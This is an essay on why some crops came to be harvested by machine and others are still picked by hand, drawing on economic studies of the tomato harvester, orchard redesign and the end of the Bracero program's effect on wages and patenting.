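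Many of California's growers also had experience with mechanization because they raised sugar beets, whose harvest had gone from hand work to machines in the 1940s. Ohio's growers, by contrast, passed over the tomato harvester for years. Runsten and LeVeen attribute this to smaller farms, worse weather, different tomato varieties, and canneries that made juice and soup rather than ketchup and paste. They report that growers switched after a strike, when a large processor adapted its plant to machine-picked fruit and used its contracts to push the harvesters.

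Machine harvesting remained more expensive in the Midwest than in California. Huffman (2012), in *The Status of Labor-saving Mechanization in U.S. Fruit and Vegetable Harvesting*, put the cost at roughly $48 a ton in the Midwest and Pennsylvania, where growers use smaller harvesters pulled by tractors, and about $28 a ton in California.

### The electronic sorter

On the early machines, people still sorted the tomatoes by hand. In the mid-1970s manufacturers added electronic color sorters, which detect the color of the tomatoes as they pass and use blasts of air to separate the ripe ones from green or rotten fruit and clumps of dirt. Along with later improvements to the machines, fields and varieties, the electronic sorters cut the number of people sorting by hand on each machine from about twelve to between two and four. They handled 19 percent of California's canning tomatoes in 1976, about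 35 percent in 1977 and virtually all by 1981.

The electronic sorter counts as automation, and it arrived more than a decade after the first harvesters. Electronics from the 1970s were good enough because the harvester had already done the hard part by removing the vines. Nothing hid the fruit, and the sorter had to distinguish only a few kinds of object by color.

Engineers later improved the shaker by using a rotating brush to knock the fruit off the vines. According to Vegetable Growers News, the brush shaker and more reliable machines together cut the remaining labor by 60 percent.

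| Harvest method | Period | Harvest labor per ton |
|---|---|---|
| Hand picking | 1950s | 5.3 hours |
| First harvesters, with hand sorters | early 1960s | 2.9 hours |
| Improved harvesters | 1970s | 1.6 hours |
| Electronic sorter and brush shaker | by 1990 | 0.4 hours |

The last figure comes from the California Department of Food and Agriculture's *Processing Tomato Production*. The total reduction is 92 percent, but the first harvesters produced a cut of only 45 percent, or 60 according to Huffman. More than half of what remained disappeared over the following decades, as engineers, breeders and growers refined a system that already worked.

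Harvesting made up almost half the cost of growing canning tomatoes when people picked them by hand. The first machines cut that share to a third, and by 1979 the electronic sorter had cut it to 16 percent.

California's output also rose, from 3 million tons in 1964 to 7.3 million in 1975 and about 12 million in 2010. The state's share of the US crop grew from about half in 1960 to more than 95 percent. Miyao and Hartsough estimate that a modern harvester averages 25 tons an hour over a season. In ideal conditions it can pick over 75 tons in an hour, a job that once took 30 people a full day.

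### Who gained and who lost

Schmitz and Seckler (1970), in *Mechanized Agriculture and Social Welfare*, weighed the savings from the harvester against the wages that pickers lost. Growers who adopted it saved $5.41 to $7.47 a ton, after paying for the machine and the interest on it. Schmitz and Seckler estimated society's gross return on research and development spending at around 1,000 percent. The net return would still have been highly favorable if the displaced workers had received full compensation for their lost wages. They received nothing, and they had no organization to demand compensation for them.

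The calculation tests whether the winners could have paid the losers and still come out ahead. The harvester passed easily, but a project can pass even if the winners never pay the losers.

Machines picked 98 percent of the 1969 crop of about 3.4 million tons, so savings of that size would have totaled roughly $18 million to $25 million that year. Some of this came from paying workers less rather than from using less labor, because the sorters earned 15 to 25 cents an hour less than the pickers had. At 2.9 hours a ton, however, the lower pay saved only 44 to 73 cents a ton, about a tenth of the saving. The rest came mainly from using fewer hours.

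Between 1964 and 1970, the price growers received fell from $27.23 to $21.67 a ton in 1967 dollars. The drop was about as large as the harvest saving, so by 1970 growers may have passed most of that saving on to canners, and perhaps to shoppers. But the price was $38.70 in 1967 and almost as high in 1974, so any single comparison is unreliable. Charlton, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *Innovations for a Shrinking Agricultural Workforce*, conclude that consumers did gain from lower prices, as the growth of fast food raised demand for machine-picked tomatoes.

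Harvest labor fell from about 379,000 worker-weeks in 1964 to 155,000 in 1970, although the crop was 12 percent larger. The university argues that new jobs in field work, transport and processing more than made up for the lost picking jobs. Runsten and LeVeen cite an estimate that the jobs gained and lost were about equal, but doubt that the displaced pickers got the new ones. Nearly all the hand pickers had been men, many of them guest workers whose program had ended, while about 80 percent of the new harvest workers were women. The disagreement is therefore mostly about who got the jobs, and Runsten and LeVeen have the better evidence on that.

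Schmitz and Seckler published before the arrival of the electronic sorter, which eliminated an estimated 12,000 to 14,000 jobs. Runsten and LeVeen argue that, unlike the first harvester, the sorter created no jobs to offset those losses. Kim, Schaible and colleagues, mostly economists at the US Department of Agriculture, later recalculated the benefits to growers and processors but left out the cost to displaced workers. By then farmworker advocates had sued the university over its use of public money for this kind of research.

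Small growers lost out too, but it is unclear how many. The Henry Ford museum reports that the number of tomato farmers had dropped by 82 percent by 1971. Runsten and LeVeen list 1,072 California growers of canning tomatoes in 1964. An 82 percent drop would have left fewer than 200 of them, but a later count found 845 in 1975. The museum's figure probably covers a different group of farmers or starts from an earlier year.

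### Flattening the apple tree

Fruit growers have been reshaping trees for some of the same reasons. In a traditional apple orchard, the fruit is scattered through a deep canopy where leaves hide much of it, and pickers spend up to a third of their time moving ladders. Newer orchards in Washington, the largest apple-growing state, usually have dwarf trees with limbs trained along trellises, according to *Supplement to Adjusting to Higher Labor Costs* (Calvin, Martin and Simnitt, 2022). These trees form a nearly flat wall of fruit that pickers can reach from a platform.

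Unlike the first tomatoes bred for machines, the new orchards also produced more fruit. Washington's apple yield per acre rose 29 percent between the seasons of 2000–2002 and 2017–2019, which Calvin and colleagues attribute to new varieties and technologies. Dwarf trees put their energy into apples rather than trunks and limbs, and they start bearing sooner, so growers had good reason to plant them even without a picking robot. But picking robots may need these trees. Charlton and colleagues describe an apple-picking robot whose developers tested it on trees trained to a V-shaped trellis and pruned to about 25 centimeters wide.

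The trellis makes apples easier to find and reach, but it does not make them ripen together. Growers can usually pick Red Delicious apples in one pass, while Honeycrisp may need four or five. Between the 2000 and 2018 seasons, Red Delicious fell from 46 percent of Washington's fresh apples to 25 percent, while growers planted more Honeycrisp because its price could justify the extra passes. Orchards became easier for machines to work in as growers moved toward a variety that takes more judgment to pick. Hanna, by contrast, changed both the shape of the tomato plant and when its fruit ripened.

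*Mechanization Efforts in Fruit Harvesting* (Vougioukas, Karkee and colleagues) notes that angled and flat canopies can raise yields and improve access for machines, but may make it harder for a robot to reach the fruit and navigate.

A few days before harvest, researchers at Washington State University and the US Department of Agriculture sprayed sweet cherry trees with a chemical that loosened the ripe fruit. Their experimental machine then bumped the branches with a rubber arm and caught the falling cherries on padded surfaces. The machine needed short, Y-shaped trees, whereas conventional cherry trees stand 20 to 25 feet tall. Huffman reported that it could cut harvest labor costs by 80 to 90 percent and bruise less fruit than hand picking.

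The cherries came off without the stems that shoppers were used to seeing, though research suggested that shoppers could adjust. As with the tomato, the researchers avoided having to detect ripe fruit. The chemical made ripe cherries easier to shake loose, much as the open cotton boll made ripe fiber easier for a spindle to catch. The machine was still experimental in 2012, so it shows that the approach is feasible but gives little indication of how fast growers would adopt it.

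### What redesign costs

A crop that suits a machine may be worse in other ways. Calvin and colleagues point out that breeding tomatoes for maximum flavor can make them more fragile and harder to harvest by machine, so breeding for toughness may mean giving up some flavor. In 1980 Mark Kramer published an essay on the change in *The Atlantic*, titled "The Ruination of the Tomato". Canneries could tolerate much of the lost flavor, but shoppers who buy fresh tomatoes notice it. Fresh tomatoes still had high hand-harvesting costs in 2016, when Vegetable Growers News listed the remaining targets for mechanization.

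Growers can accept the waste from harvesting a field in a single pass when they save more on labor than the lost fruit is worth. Each discarded piece costs them more when the fruit sells at a high price, as fresh berries do.

Perennial crops also take much longer to change. Tomatoes are annuals, so a grower can plant a new variety the following spring, and the share of California's tomatoes picked by machine rose from 3.5 percent to 92 percent in the four years after 1964. Young apple trees take several years to bear a full crop, and growers are reluctant to pull out productive old trees. Robots that need flat trees therefore can't spread faster than growers replant their orchards.

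The change in apple varieties gives a rough idea of how quickly Washington growers have switched to dwarf trees on trellises, though Calvin and colleagues do not estimate how much of the state's apple acreage now has them. Red Delicious lost not quite half its share of the fresh crop in 18 years. Raisin growers have been slower. In the 1960s, researchers developed a way to dry raisin grapes on the vine and harvest them by machine, but it requires new vines and trellises, and by 2017 growers were using it on only about 9 percent of California's raisin acreage.

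## Why did some crops stay hand-picked?

Growers of many crops never got the combination that worked for the canning tomato: a plant bred for the machine, a single harvest and a buyer who did not mind bruises. A harvesting manual from UC ANR, the University of California's agriculture division, notes that very few crops have switched to machine harvest since the 1960s, despite considerable research. Engineers had already built machines for the easiest crops. The crops still picked by hand tend to have several of these properties:

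- They ripen unevenly, which makes a once-over harvest wasteful.
- They bruise when something shakes, drops or squeezes them.
- Leaves and branches hide them. Whitney (2006), in *History*, a University of Florida account of orange harvesting, describes a robotic arm from the 1980s whose vision system could properly identify only about 75 percent of the oranges on a tree.
- The plant has to survive the harvest, because it will bear again a few days later, as strawberries do, or for another twenty years, as orange trees do.
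- Growers sell them fresh, to shoppers who look at each piece.
- Too few farms grow them to repay a company for developing a machine. By Calvin and colleagues' estimate, 70 harvesters could pick all of California's cantaloupes even if the whole crop ripened at once. Tomato growers bought 250 harvesters in 1965 alone, according to Huffman.

The table scores eleven crops on these properties. The scores are rough judgments based mostly on Calvin and colleagues' case studies, and they describe each crop as growers raise it now.

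| Crop | Ripens unevenly | Bruises easily | Hidden by leaves | Plant must survive | Sold fresh | Small market for a machine | Main harvest method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canning tomatoes | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Machine |
| Tart cherries | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Machine |
| Wine grapes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No | Machine |
| Blueberries for processing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Machine |
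| Blueberries for fresh sale | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Hand and machine |
| Juice oranges | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Hand |
| Fresh apples | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Hand |
| Iceberg lettuce | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No | Hand |
| Cantaloupes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Hand |
| Table grapes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Hand |
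| Strawberries | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Hand |

Whether a crop is sold fresh best predicts whether it is still picked by hand. People do much or all of the picking for the fresh crops in the table, while machines harvest all the processing crops except juice oranges. Whether the fruit is hidden matters less, because a machine that shakes the whole plant doesn't need to see what it is harvesting, but it does matter for a robot that picks one piece at a time.

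Damage is probably the main obstacle to harvesting fresh crops by machine. Machines can dig potatoes and carrots for the fresh market because the soil cushions the crop, and they can shake nuts from trees because the shells protect the kernels.

### One shaker, three fruits

A trunk shaker with a catching frame grips a tree and shakes it until the fruit falls. It has two halves, one on each side of the tree. One shakes the tree and the other catches the fruit on a sloping table.

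Michigan's tart cherry growers adopted mechanical tree shakers in the 1960s because processors could accept some bruising. California growers of processing plums use a similar machine. Ripe plums come off easily, so the shaking doesn't damage the tree.

Fresh apples are harder to harvest by machine because an apple falling through a tall tree can hit branches, and shoppers notice the marks. *A review of visual perception technology for intelligent fruit harvesting robots* reports that early vibration harvesters often damaged fruit significantly. In the three seasons from 2017, Washington growers received an average of $753 a ton for fresh apples but $175 a ton for apples sold to processors, so an apple too bruised to sell fresh lost about three-quarters of its value. Sarig's *Mechanical Harvesting of Fruit* still described soft fresh-market fruit such as apples and pears as a major hurdle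 after some 60 years of intensive work on fruit harvesting.

Florida's oranges seemed more like the cherries, since more than 95 percent of them become juice. But ripe oranges stay firmly attached to the tree, so a machine has to shake harder. The Valencia variety, about half of Florida's orange crop when the research began, also takes fifteen months to mature, so a machine shaking down this year's oranges can knock off next year's small green fruit too.

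Florida's researchers measured the combined effect with a simple formula:

harvesting efficiency = share of the crop recovered × (1 − share of next year's yield lost)

In Whitney's example, a machine that removes 90 percent of the oranges and cuts the next crop by 10 percent has an efficiency of 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. For late-season Valencias, shaking cut the next crop by up to 40 percent. At a 40 percent loss, the same machine's efficiency would be 54 percent.

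Engineers began in the 1950s by blasting trees with air and water, then tried devices that imitated hand picking. These devices usually removed less than 70 percent of the fruit because they could not reach far enough into the tree. Shakers did better, and chemists looked for a spray that would loosen ripe oranges without affecting the green ones. In one Valencia trial, a spray called Release raised harvesting efficiency from about 66 percent to between 80 and 85 percent. The Environmental Protection Agency allowed experimental use of Release but never approved it for sale. Sprays were also unreliable because cool weather, or rain within two hours of spraying, usually ruined the effect. Machine harvesting peaked at 220,000 boxes in 1974–75, a tiny amount for a state whose citrus crop reached 284 million boxes in 1980. Severe freezes then destroyed many groves, and the research ended by the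 mid-1980s.

Orange growers tried again in the 1990s, when groves were expanding and prices were low. The $10 million they spent between 1997 and 2005 was part of a longer effort. *Citrus Mechanical Harvesting*, from the University of Florida's agricultural institute (UF/IFAS), puts the industry's spending at $1 million to $2 million a year from 1995 to 2012, or roughly $18 million to $36 million. *Adoption of Mechanical Harvesting for Sweet Orange Trees in Florida* (Moseley, House and Roka, 2012) reports that the mechanically harvested area grew from 6,500 acres in 1999–2000 to more than 35,000 by 2008. Growers who used the machines well saved 20 to 30 cents a box. Huffman describes the trunk shaker as the main machine, but Growing Produce's *Mechanical Harvesting in Citrus is Always Advancing* reports that canopy shakers, which shake the branches instead, harvested most of the mechanized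 acreage in 2006–07.

Many growers avoided the machines because they saw them leave broken branches, scuffed bark and fallen leaves. Earlier trials had found no lasting harm, but they covered only a few trees per plot and lasted at most four seasons, while growers expected a tree to produce for at least twenty years. Moseley and colleagues therefore studied ten years of yields from four commercial operations, allowing for tree age, variety and a hurricane. They found no immediate or long-term harm to yields, but they included only growers who had used the machines for at least five years. Growers whose trees had suffered badly would probably have stopped sooner, so the result may be too favorable.

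Without a loosening spray, the machines still could not harvest the late Valencias, nearly 40 percent of the Valencia crop. Farm Progress (2012) reported that the big chemical companies had turned down the spray because citrus acreage was too small to interest their shareholders, and that a smaller firm had taken it on. The small market deterred these suppliers, even though several companies were willing to build the harvester. *The U.S. Produce Industry and Labor* (Calvin and Martin, 2010) described mechanization as stalled while the industry waited for the EPA.

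Then citrus greening, an incurable disease, reached Florida in 2005 and weakened the trees. According to UF/IFAS, active research ended around 2013 because of both the disease and trouble registering the spray. Florida's orange production fell from 244 million boxes in 1998 to 12 million in 2024–25, according to The Packer's *How Florida Citrus is Fighting Back Against Greening Disease*. UF/IFAS's *Economic Considerations* concludes that machines are now unlikely to pay for themselves because each acre yields so little fruit. A forecaster in 2008 who expected acreage to keep rising would have been badly wrong, and could not have learned this by testing the machine.

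### What the hand workers do

A strawberry picker walks between two raised beds with a light wheelbarrow that holds the plastic boxes stores sell the fruit in. The picker works both beds, taking berries that are at least two-thirds red. The picker must also remove rotten or misshapen berries, because leaving them in the field spreads disease. Crews may pick the same field 40 to 50 times in a season. Calvin and colleagues report that a worker typically fills eight or nine trays an hour, each holding eight one-pound boxes. That is about one packed pound every 50 to 56 seconds, including trips to the end of the row.

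A machine that replaced a berry picker would have to find the berries, judge their color, remove the bad ones and pack the good ones without hurting the plant. The machine in use in California in 2020 worked only early in the season, before the leaves grew thick enough to hide the fruit, and people still had to sort and pack what it picked.

Iceberg lettuce ripens more evenly, with about 80 percent of the heads mature on the first pass. Workers follow a slow-moving platform, cut the mature heads, strip off damaged outer leaves and place the heads on a conveyor belt. Others on the platform seal the heads in plastic film and pack them into cartons. A cutting machine has to lift each heavy head before it cuts, or dirt sticks to the cut surface and somebody has to wash it. Iceberg also damages easily and grows nearly flat to the ground, according to the University of Cambridge's *Robot uses machine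 learning to harvest lettuce*.

One company developed a machine that cut iceberg lettuce for bagged salads with jets of water, harvesting the whole field in one pass. Growers were interested, but the company did not complete the project. Meanwhile, the salad industry began coring lettuce in the field instead of the factory, which saved on transport. A harvester then had to core the lettuce as well, which is difficult to do by machine.

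Table grape crews pack the fruit in the vineyard. On a typical team, two pickers cut bunches into plastic tubs and a third worker wheels the tubs to the end of the row, where a packer trims each bunch and bags or boxes it for the store. Harvesting and packing take about 350 hours of labor an acre, and pruning, thinning and other work before the harvest take another 338.

Machines pick more than 80 percent of California's wine grapes, which grow on vines similar to those of table grapes. The machines' rods knock the grapes off, which is fine for fruit that a winery is about to crush. Shoppers buy table grapes in intact bunches, so this method would ruin the product. Calvin and colleagues reported in 2022 that nobody was developing a table grape harvester. Even a successful one might save less labor than it seems, because people would still have to pack the grapes. UC ANR makes the same point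 about many vegetables, which can take much longer to trim, wrap and box than to pick.

### Blueberries and the effect of the buyer

Blueberries ripen unevenly, bruise easily and grow on bushes that must survive the harvest, whether the fruit is sold fresh or for processing. Comparing fresh and processed blueberries therefore isolates the effect of the buyer. A comparison of tomatoes and strawberries cannot do this because the crops themselves also differ.

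Growers long used machines to pick blueberries only for processing, because damaged fruit can still be sold for that use. Between 2017 and 2019, the US produced an average of 328 million pounds of blueberries a year for the fresh market and 253 million for processing. Hand pickers go through the field several times and take only ripe berries. The machine straddles a row of bushes and uses rods and air to knock the ripe berries onto conveyor belts, but it also collects some unripe fruit, bruises some berries and drops others on the ground. The share of berries fit for fresh sale is up to 20 percent lower than with hand picking.

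Many growers now harvest the same bushes both by hand and by machine. They hire people for the first pass, when most of the berries go to the fresh market, and switch to machines for later passes. By then prices have dropped, and pickers want more per pound because the remaining berries take longer to find. As wages have risen and machines have improved, more growers have also used machines for fresh berries. This is less risky because they can still sell bruised berries for processing. Table grape growers don't have that option, because shaken bunches are worth little in any market.

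The buyer also affects how lettuce is harvested. Workers cut leaf lettuce by hand for sale in cartons, while machines cut it for bagged salads. One manufacturer estimates that its machine for baby leaves lowers the harvest cost from 28 cents a pound to less than one cent. Iceberg is an exception. It is harder to harvest by machine for salad companies, because they want the core removed in the field.

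### Lawsuits and research money

Some people blame politics for the shortage of new machines. After the tomato harvester put many pickers out of work, California Rural Legal Assistance brought a class action on behalf of farm workers. According to Science for the People, a left-wing science magazine, it asked a court to stop the University of California from spending public money on research that would reduce farm jobs. But The Henry Ford says growers sued because the university had neglected small farms. Both groups lost out, so both may have been plaintiffs. The university opened a center for small farms in 1979, and de la Peña credits the lawsuit with making its researchers more attentive to the effects on workers.

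The federal government also reduced its support for harvest mechanization. In 1979 the US agriculture secretary, Bob Bergland, refused to fund research that would replace farm workers with machines. Little federal money went to harvest machines until 2008, when Congress created a grant program for fruits, vegetables and other specialty crops. Whitney reports that the US Department of Agriculture drastically cut its spending on citrus harvesting in this period.

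In *Replacing humans with machines*, Baur and Iles use archives to follow efforts to mechanize tomatoes, nuts, peaches and lettuce in California between 1945 and 1980. They argue that a machine gained momentum when the people involved came to agree on which human abilities it should copy and which workers it should replace. How far they agreed varied by crop, depending on biology but also on supply chains, money, and beliefs about race, gender and immigration. Engineers described their work as a struggle against nature, which Baur and Iles think hid conflicts among agribusiness, farmers and farm workers.

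### How much does each account explain?

The university's research program offers a way to compare the two accounts. *Mechanization in Agriculture*, a 1969 paper by the Davis engineer Bainer, lists the crops that the program took on first: tomatoes, asparagus, lettuce, raisin and wine grapes, prunes, olives, peaches and walnuts. Plant scientists worked with the engineers on every one. Machines now harvest the canning tomatoes and most of the wine grapes, and are standard for prunes, olives, walnuts and canning peaches. People still pick the asparagus and most of the lettuce, both grown mainly for fresh sale. Since the same institution started work on all of these crops, the differences among them probably explain much of why some are still picked by hand.

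Although raisins are a processed crop and a modified wine grape harvester has been available for them since 2001, machines harvested only 30 percent of California's raisin acreage in 2019. Calvin and colleagues point to older growers on small farms, cheap imports and a good supply of workers. Napa Valley's wine grapes are an even clearer case of human choice. The university runs a fully mechanized vineyard there that produces higher yields of better fruit, but many makers of expensive wine insist on hand work, perhaps because they think their customers expect it.

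Baur and Iles could also object that the properties in the table are not fixed. The canning tomato ripened unevenly and broke easily until breeders changed it and canneries agreed to take the result. Whether that happens for another crop depends on who is willing to organize and pay for it. Calvin and colleagues say the cantaloupe industry has no way to bring breeders, engineers and sellers together as the tomato industry did. One large grower built a harvester anyway. It replaces a crew of 30 with seven sorters, but packers discard 20 percent of its melons, and nobody else uses it. Lettuce companies compete with one another and mostly develop their own machines in private. So a crop's properties are a good guide to how much work a machine would need, while the organization of the industry helps determine whether anybody does that work.

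Research funding explains less, because the slowdown began before the cuts. According to UC ANR, few additional crops were mechanized after the 1960s, but the federal government did not refuse to fund the research until 1979. In Florida, engineers had worked on oranges for about two decades before the cuts without finding a profitable system. When growers replaced the federal money with their own in the 1990s, they still could not get the spray approved or save the trees from disease.

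The cuts probably hurt small crops such as melons most, since private companies had little reason to pay for the research instead. It is hard to say how much harm they did, because growers were under little pressure to mechanize in those years anyway. The Center for Immigration Studies, a think tank that favors less immigration, argues that growers could delay mechanizing because workers remained plentiful from 1980 to 1995.

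## Did losing workers bring machines sooner?

The Bracero program ended on December 31, 1964, and within three years California's growers were using machines to pick most of their canning tomatoes. They could already buy a harvester and plant a tomato that suited it when the program ended, so losing the workers may not have been the only cause. Lettuce growers depended on foreign workers about twice as heavily but had no machine to buy. Forecasts that a labor shortage will bring robots depend on whether scarcity leads people to invent new machines or only to buy existing ones.

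### Why scarce labor could help or hurt invention

The economist John Hicks proposed in 1932 that inventors try to save on whatever is expensive, an idea known as induced innovation. Hayami and Ruttan used it in 1970 to explain why American and Japanese farming developed so differently between 1880 and 1960. American farmers had plenty of land and few workers, so they took up machines that let each worker cover more ground. Japanese farmers had little land, so they took up fertilizer and improved seed that raised the yield of each field.

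The opposing argument is about market size, since the inventor of a better tool for farm workers sells fewer of them when there are fewer workers. *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change* (San, 2023) presents both arguments as simple models.

In the first model, a tool makes each worker more productive. Output is A × L^β, where L is the number of workers and A rises with the number and quantity of tools in use. An inventor's profit from one tool is proportional to L^(β/(1 − α)), where α and β are fractions that measure how much output responds to extra tools and extra workers. The exponent is positive, so profit grows with the workforce. Some tools cost more to invent than others, and inventors develop every tool whose profit covers its cost, so they develop fewer tools when there are fewer workers.

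In the second model, a machine replaces workers. A farm can do each task by hand or by machine, so the inventor cannot charge more than the wages the machine saves. Suppose a machine costs the inventor $8 to make for every hour of picking it replaces. If pickers earn $10 an hour, the inventor can make a profit of up to $2 per hour replaced. If a labor shortage raises pay to $12, that profit can rise to $4, although farms will buy fewer machines at the higher price. By raising wages, a labor shortage makes more machines worth inventing.

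This second effect, in which a scarcity of workers brings more invention, occurs only in a middle range of wages. If wages are lower than the cost of building the machine, nobody invents it, and a modest rise in wages doesn't change that. If wages are already so high that the maker would not want to charge more for the machine, a further rise doesn't lead to more invention either.

San puts a new fertilizer in the first model and the tomato harvester in the second. Mechanical aids are harder to classify, because a picking platform makes each picker more productive but also lets a grower pick the same orchard with fewer people. Economists can't tell from theory which effect is larger, so they have looked for cases in which farms suddenly lost workers for reasons unrelated to machines.

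### What happened to wages after 1964

The end of the Bracero program is the best of those cases. The US government ended it mainly to help American farm workers, arguing that Mexican workers held down their pay. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, tested that argument and examined how growers responded. They describe the policy as excluding almost half a million workers, roughly the number who came each year at the program's peak in the 1950s. By 1964 fewer than 200,000 were coming, partly because in 1962 the government had sharply raised the wage that employers had to pay them.

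Clemens and colleagues assembled the first figures on Mexican workers for most states, using monthly counts in government and presidential archives from a mail survey of 20,000 to 25,000 farmers. They then grouped the states by the share of seasonal farm labor that Mexican workers had made up in 1955. The share was more than a fifth in Arkansas, Arizona, California, New Mexico, South Dakota and Texas, and averaged about a third across the six. It averaged 3 to 4 percent in a second group, and the remaining states had no Mexican workers. If the policy had worked as intended, farm wages after 1964 should have risen faster in the six states than elsewhere.

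Wages followed similar paths in the first two groups of states, and in both they rose more slowly than in the states that had never had Braceros, though the difference was too small to distinguish statistically from zero. The 2017 working-paper version includes a model that predicts the wage rise in a state that lost 30 percent of its seasonal workers. It predicts a rise of about 12 percent if farms had changed nothing, and about 3 percent if they had bought more of their usual equipment but kept the same methods and crops. The observed wages are statistically inconsistent with both figures.

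American workers did not take the vacant jobs either. Local hiring rose briefly in the six states between 1964 and 1966, but it also rose in states that had lost no workers. Unauthorized workers did not fill the gap at first. The Mexican government recorded 179,298 Braceros leaving for the United States in 1964 and 179,535 returning, and arrests at the border barely rose for several years.

Clemens and colleagues explain how farms could lose a third of their seasonal workers without wages rising. In their explanation, some growers pick a crop by hand and others by machine because the two methods cost about the same. When workers become scarce, pay starts to rise and more growers switch to machines, which reduces the demand for pickers until pay falls back to where it was. The lasting change is that machines pick a larger share of the crop. For a crop with no machine, wages can rise, but only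 until growers plant less of it.

### Which growers bought machines and which cut output

Clemens and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing crops with and without machines. California's tomato growers switched to machines within a few years of losing the Braceros, while Ohio's growers, who had employed few Braceros, did not. This is some evidence that losing workers sped up mechanization, but Ohio's growers had other reasons to wait, such as smaller farms.

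The evidence on cotton covers more states. Machine picking spread faster after 1964 in the states that had relied more on Braceros, and while the program lasted, states used more machines when they had fewer Braceros. The change was modest nationally because machines already picked 78 percent of the main type of American cotton by 1964. Sugar beet growers had mechanized the harvest years earlier, but many still used hand crews to thin and weed the young plants, and only about 40 percent of farms had mechanized that job. Machine thinning also spread faster in the states that had relied more on Braceros, though the figures stop in 1965, one year after the program ended.

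Growers of other crops had no such choice. In the states that had lost the most workers, output of asparagus, fresh strawberries, lettuce, celery and pickling cucumbers fell sharply relative to other states and did not recover. Tomato and cotton output dipped only slightly and briefly. Output of sugar beets, which were only partly ready for mechanization, fell more than tomato output but eventually recovered. Citrus is the exception, because its decline began in 1962, before the program ended.

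These are relative changes between states, so some of the lost production may have moved to places that had never used Braceros. Clemens and colleagues also accept that other explanations are possible. But the pattern across crops is hard to explain without machines, because the same policy affected all of these growers in the same year and those with a machine available lost the least output.

Losing workers made tomato growers adopt the harvester sooner. It could do little to speed up the harvester's development, because the machine was already on sale by then. The threat of losing workers may have sped up development in 1959, when growers finally paid for a crash program.

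### More patents for the crops that lost workers

San tested whether scarcity also produces new inventions. The study covers 16 crops that used substantial foreign labor in 1964. Foreign workers did 55 percent of the seasonal work in lettuce and 2 percent in tobacco. Nearly all of them were Mexican, so San used the foreign share to measure how much of its labor each crop lost.

San then searched the full text of US patents for harvesting and mowing equipment and assigned each one to the first of the 16 crops it mentioned. This produced 2,463 patents with application dates from 1948 to 1985. The main calculation compares how patenting changed after 1964 in crops that had relied heavily on foreign workers and in crops that had not:

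ln(expected patents) = β × foreign share × after 1964 + crop effect + year effect

The crop effect accounts for some crops always attracting more patents, and the year effect accounts for ups and downs that all crops share. San estimated β at about 3.3, so each additional percentage point of foreign labor was associated with about 3.3 percent more harvesting patents per year after 1964. A crop whose foreign share was 16 points higher, a typical difference within the group, would have received about 71 percent more. For the average crop, that is almost three patents a year on top of four. When San gave more weight to patents that later inventors cited often, the estimate fell to 2.3 percent per point.

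The increase began as soon as the program ended, peaked three or four years later and lasted for at least 15 years. San infers from the quick start that some inventions were nearly ready and that the shortage prompted their owners to act. Since the rate stayed high, most of the later patents were probably for new ideas. The shortage seems to have mattered most for the tasks that used the most labor. Harvesting took half of the working hours on the average crop, and the effect there was about 3.1 percent a point. The effect was 0.9 percent for cultivating, which took about a quarter of the hours, and slightly negative for working the soil. Neither of these two estimates is clearly different from zero.

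San tested whether foreign workers were concentrated in crops where inventors were about to make progress anyway. Before 1965, patenting trends did not differ between crops with many Braceros and crops with few. When San used only the part of each crop's foreign share predicted by its distance from Mexico or by the 1940 Mexican population of the counties that grew it, the estimates were between 3.0 and 4.9 percent. The most technically similar crops, judged by how often the same patents mentioned both, did not tend to have similar shares of foreign workers.

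San's counts for individual crops show a less clear pattern than the average. The table gives patents per year because the two periods differ in length.

| Crop | Foreign share of seasonal work, 1964 | Harvesting patents a year, 1948–64 | Harvesting patents a year, 1965–85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lettuce | 55% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Sugarcane | 47% | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Celery | 32% | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Melons | 28% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
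| Cucumbers | 27% | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Tomatoes | 26% | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Citrus | 22% | 2.5 | 7.6 |
| Sugar beets | 20% | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| Asparagus | 19% | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| Strawberries | 14% | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Apples | 4% | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Cotton | 4% | 29.1 | 13.2 |
| Potatoes | 4% | 8.2 | 3.5 |
| Grapes | 3% | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Beans | 2% | 7.5 | 7.1 |
| Tobacco | 2% | 4.5 | 6.2 |

In the ten crops with foreign-worker shares of 14 percent or more, patents a year doubled. In the six others they fell by about a quarter, but without cotton and potatoes they rose by about half. Growers already owned good cotton pickers by 1964, which left inventors less to do and may explain part of the gap between the two groups. Grapes narrow the gap, because they used few foreign workers but had the largest increase of any crop. Leaving them out as well cuts the rise in the remaining three lightly exposed crops to 15 percent.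 The direction of San's result looks sound, but with only 16 crops, a few of them strongly affect its size.

San also asked whether the new machines made up for the lost workers. Between 1950 and 1982, land in the counties that had relied most on Braceros lost value compared with land in other counties, and the loss was lasting. No such pattern appeared in states outside the program. Land in the counties that had relied most on Braceros should have gained value if being forced to modernize had been good for farms, so growers who had fought to keep the program seem to have judged their interests correctly.

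San infers that if plentiful labor discourages machines that replace workers, AI that displaces people from some jobs will add to the supply of labor for others and weaken the reason to automate them. For instance, office workers who lose their jobs to software and look for manual work could hold down wages in the jobs that robot makers hope to automate. The size of this effect depends on how many of them would accept such work, and few Americans took the Braceros' jobs in 1965.

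### Lettuce got patents but no harvester

Lettuce had the highest exposure of all 16 crops. Its patents went from nine in 17 years to 16 in 21 years, a 44 percent increase in the number per year. Taken literally, San's estimate implies that patents for such a crop would have risen about sixfold compared with those for a crop that used no foreign labor. People still cut most lettuce by hand six decades later.

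Clemens and colleagues report that lettuce crews began to cut less selectively, taking more of the field at each pass, and that growers used more machinery to pack the heads into shipping boxes. Growers mechanized the easier work around the cutting, and in the exposed states they also produced less.

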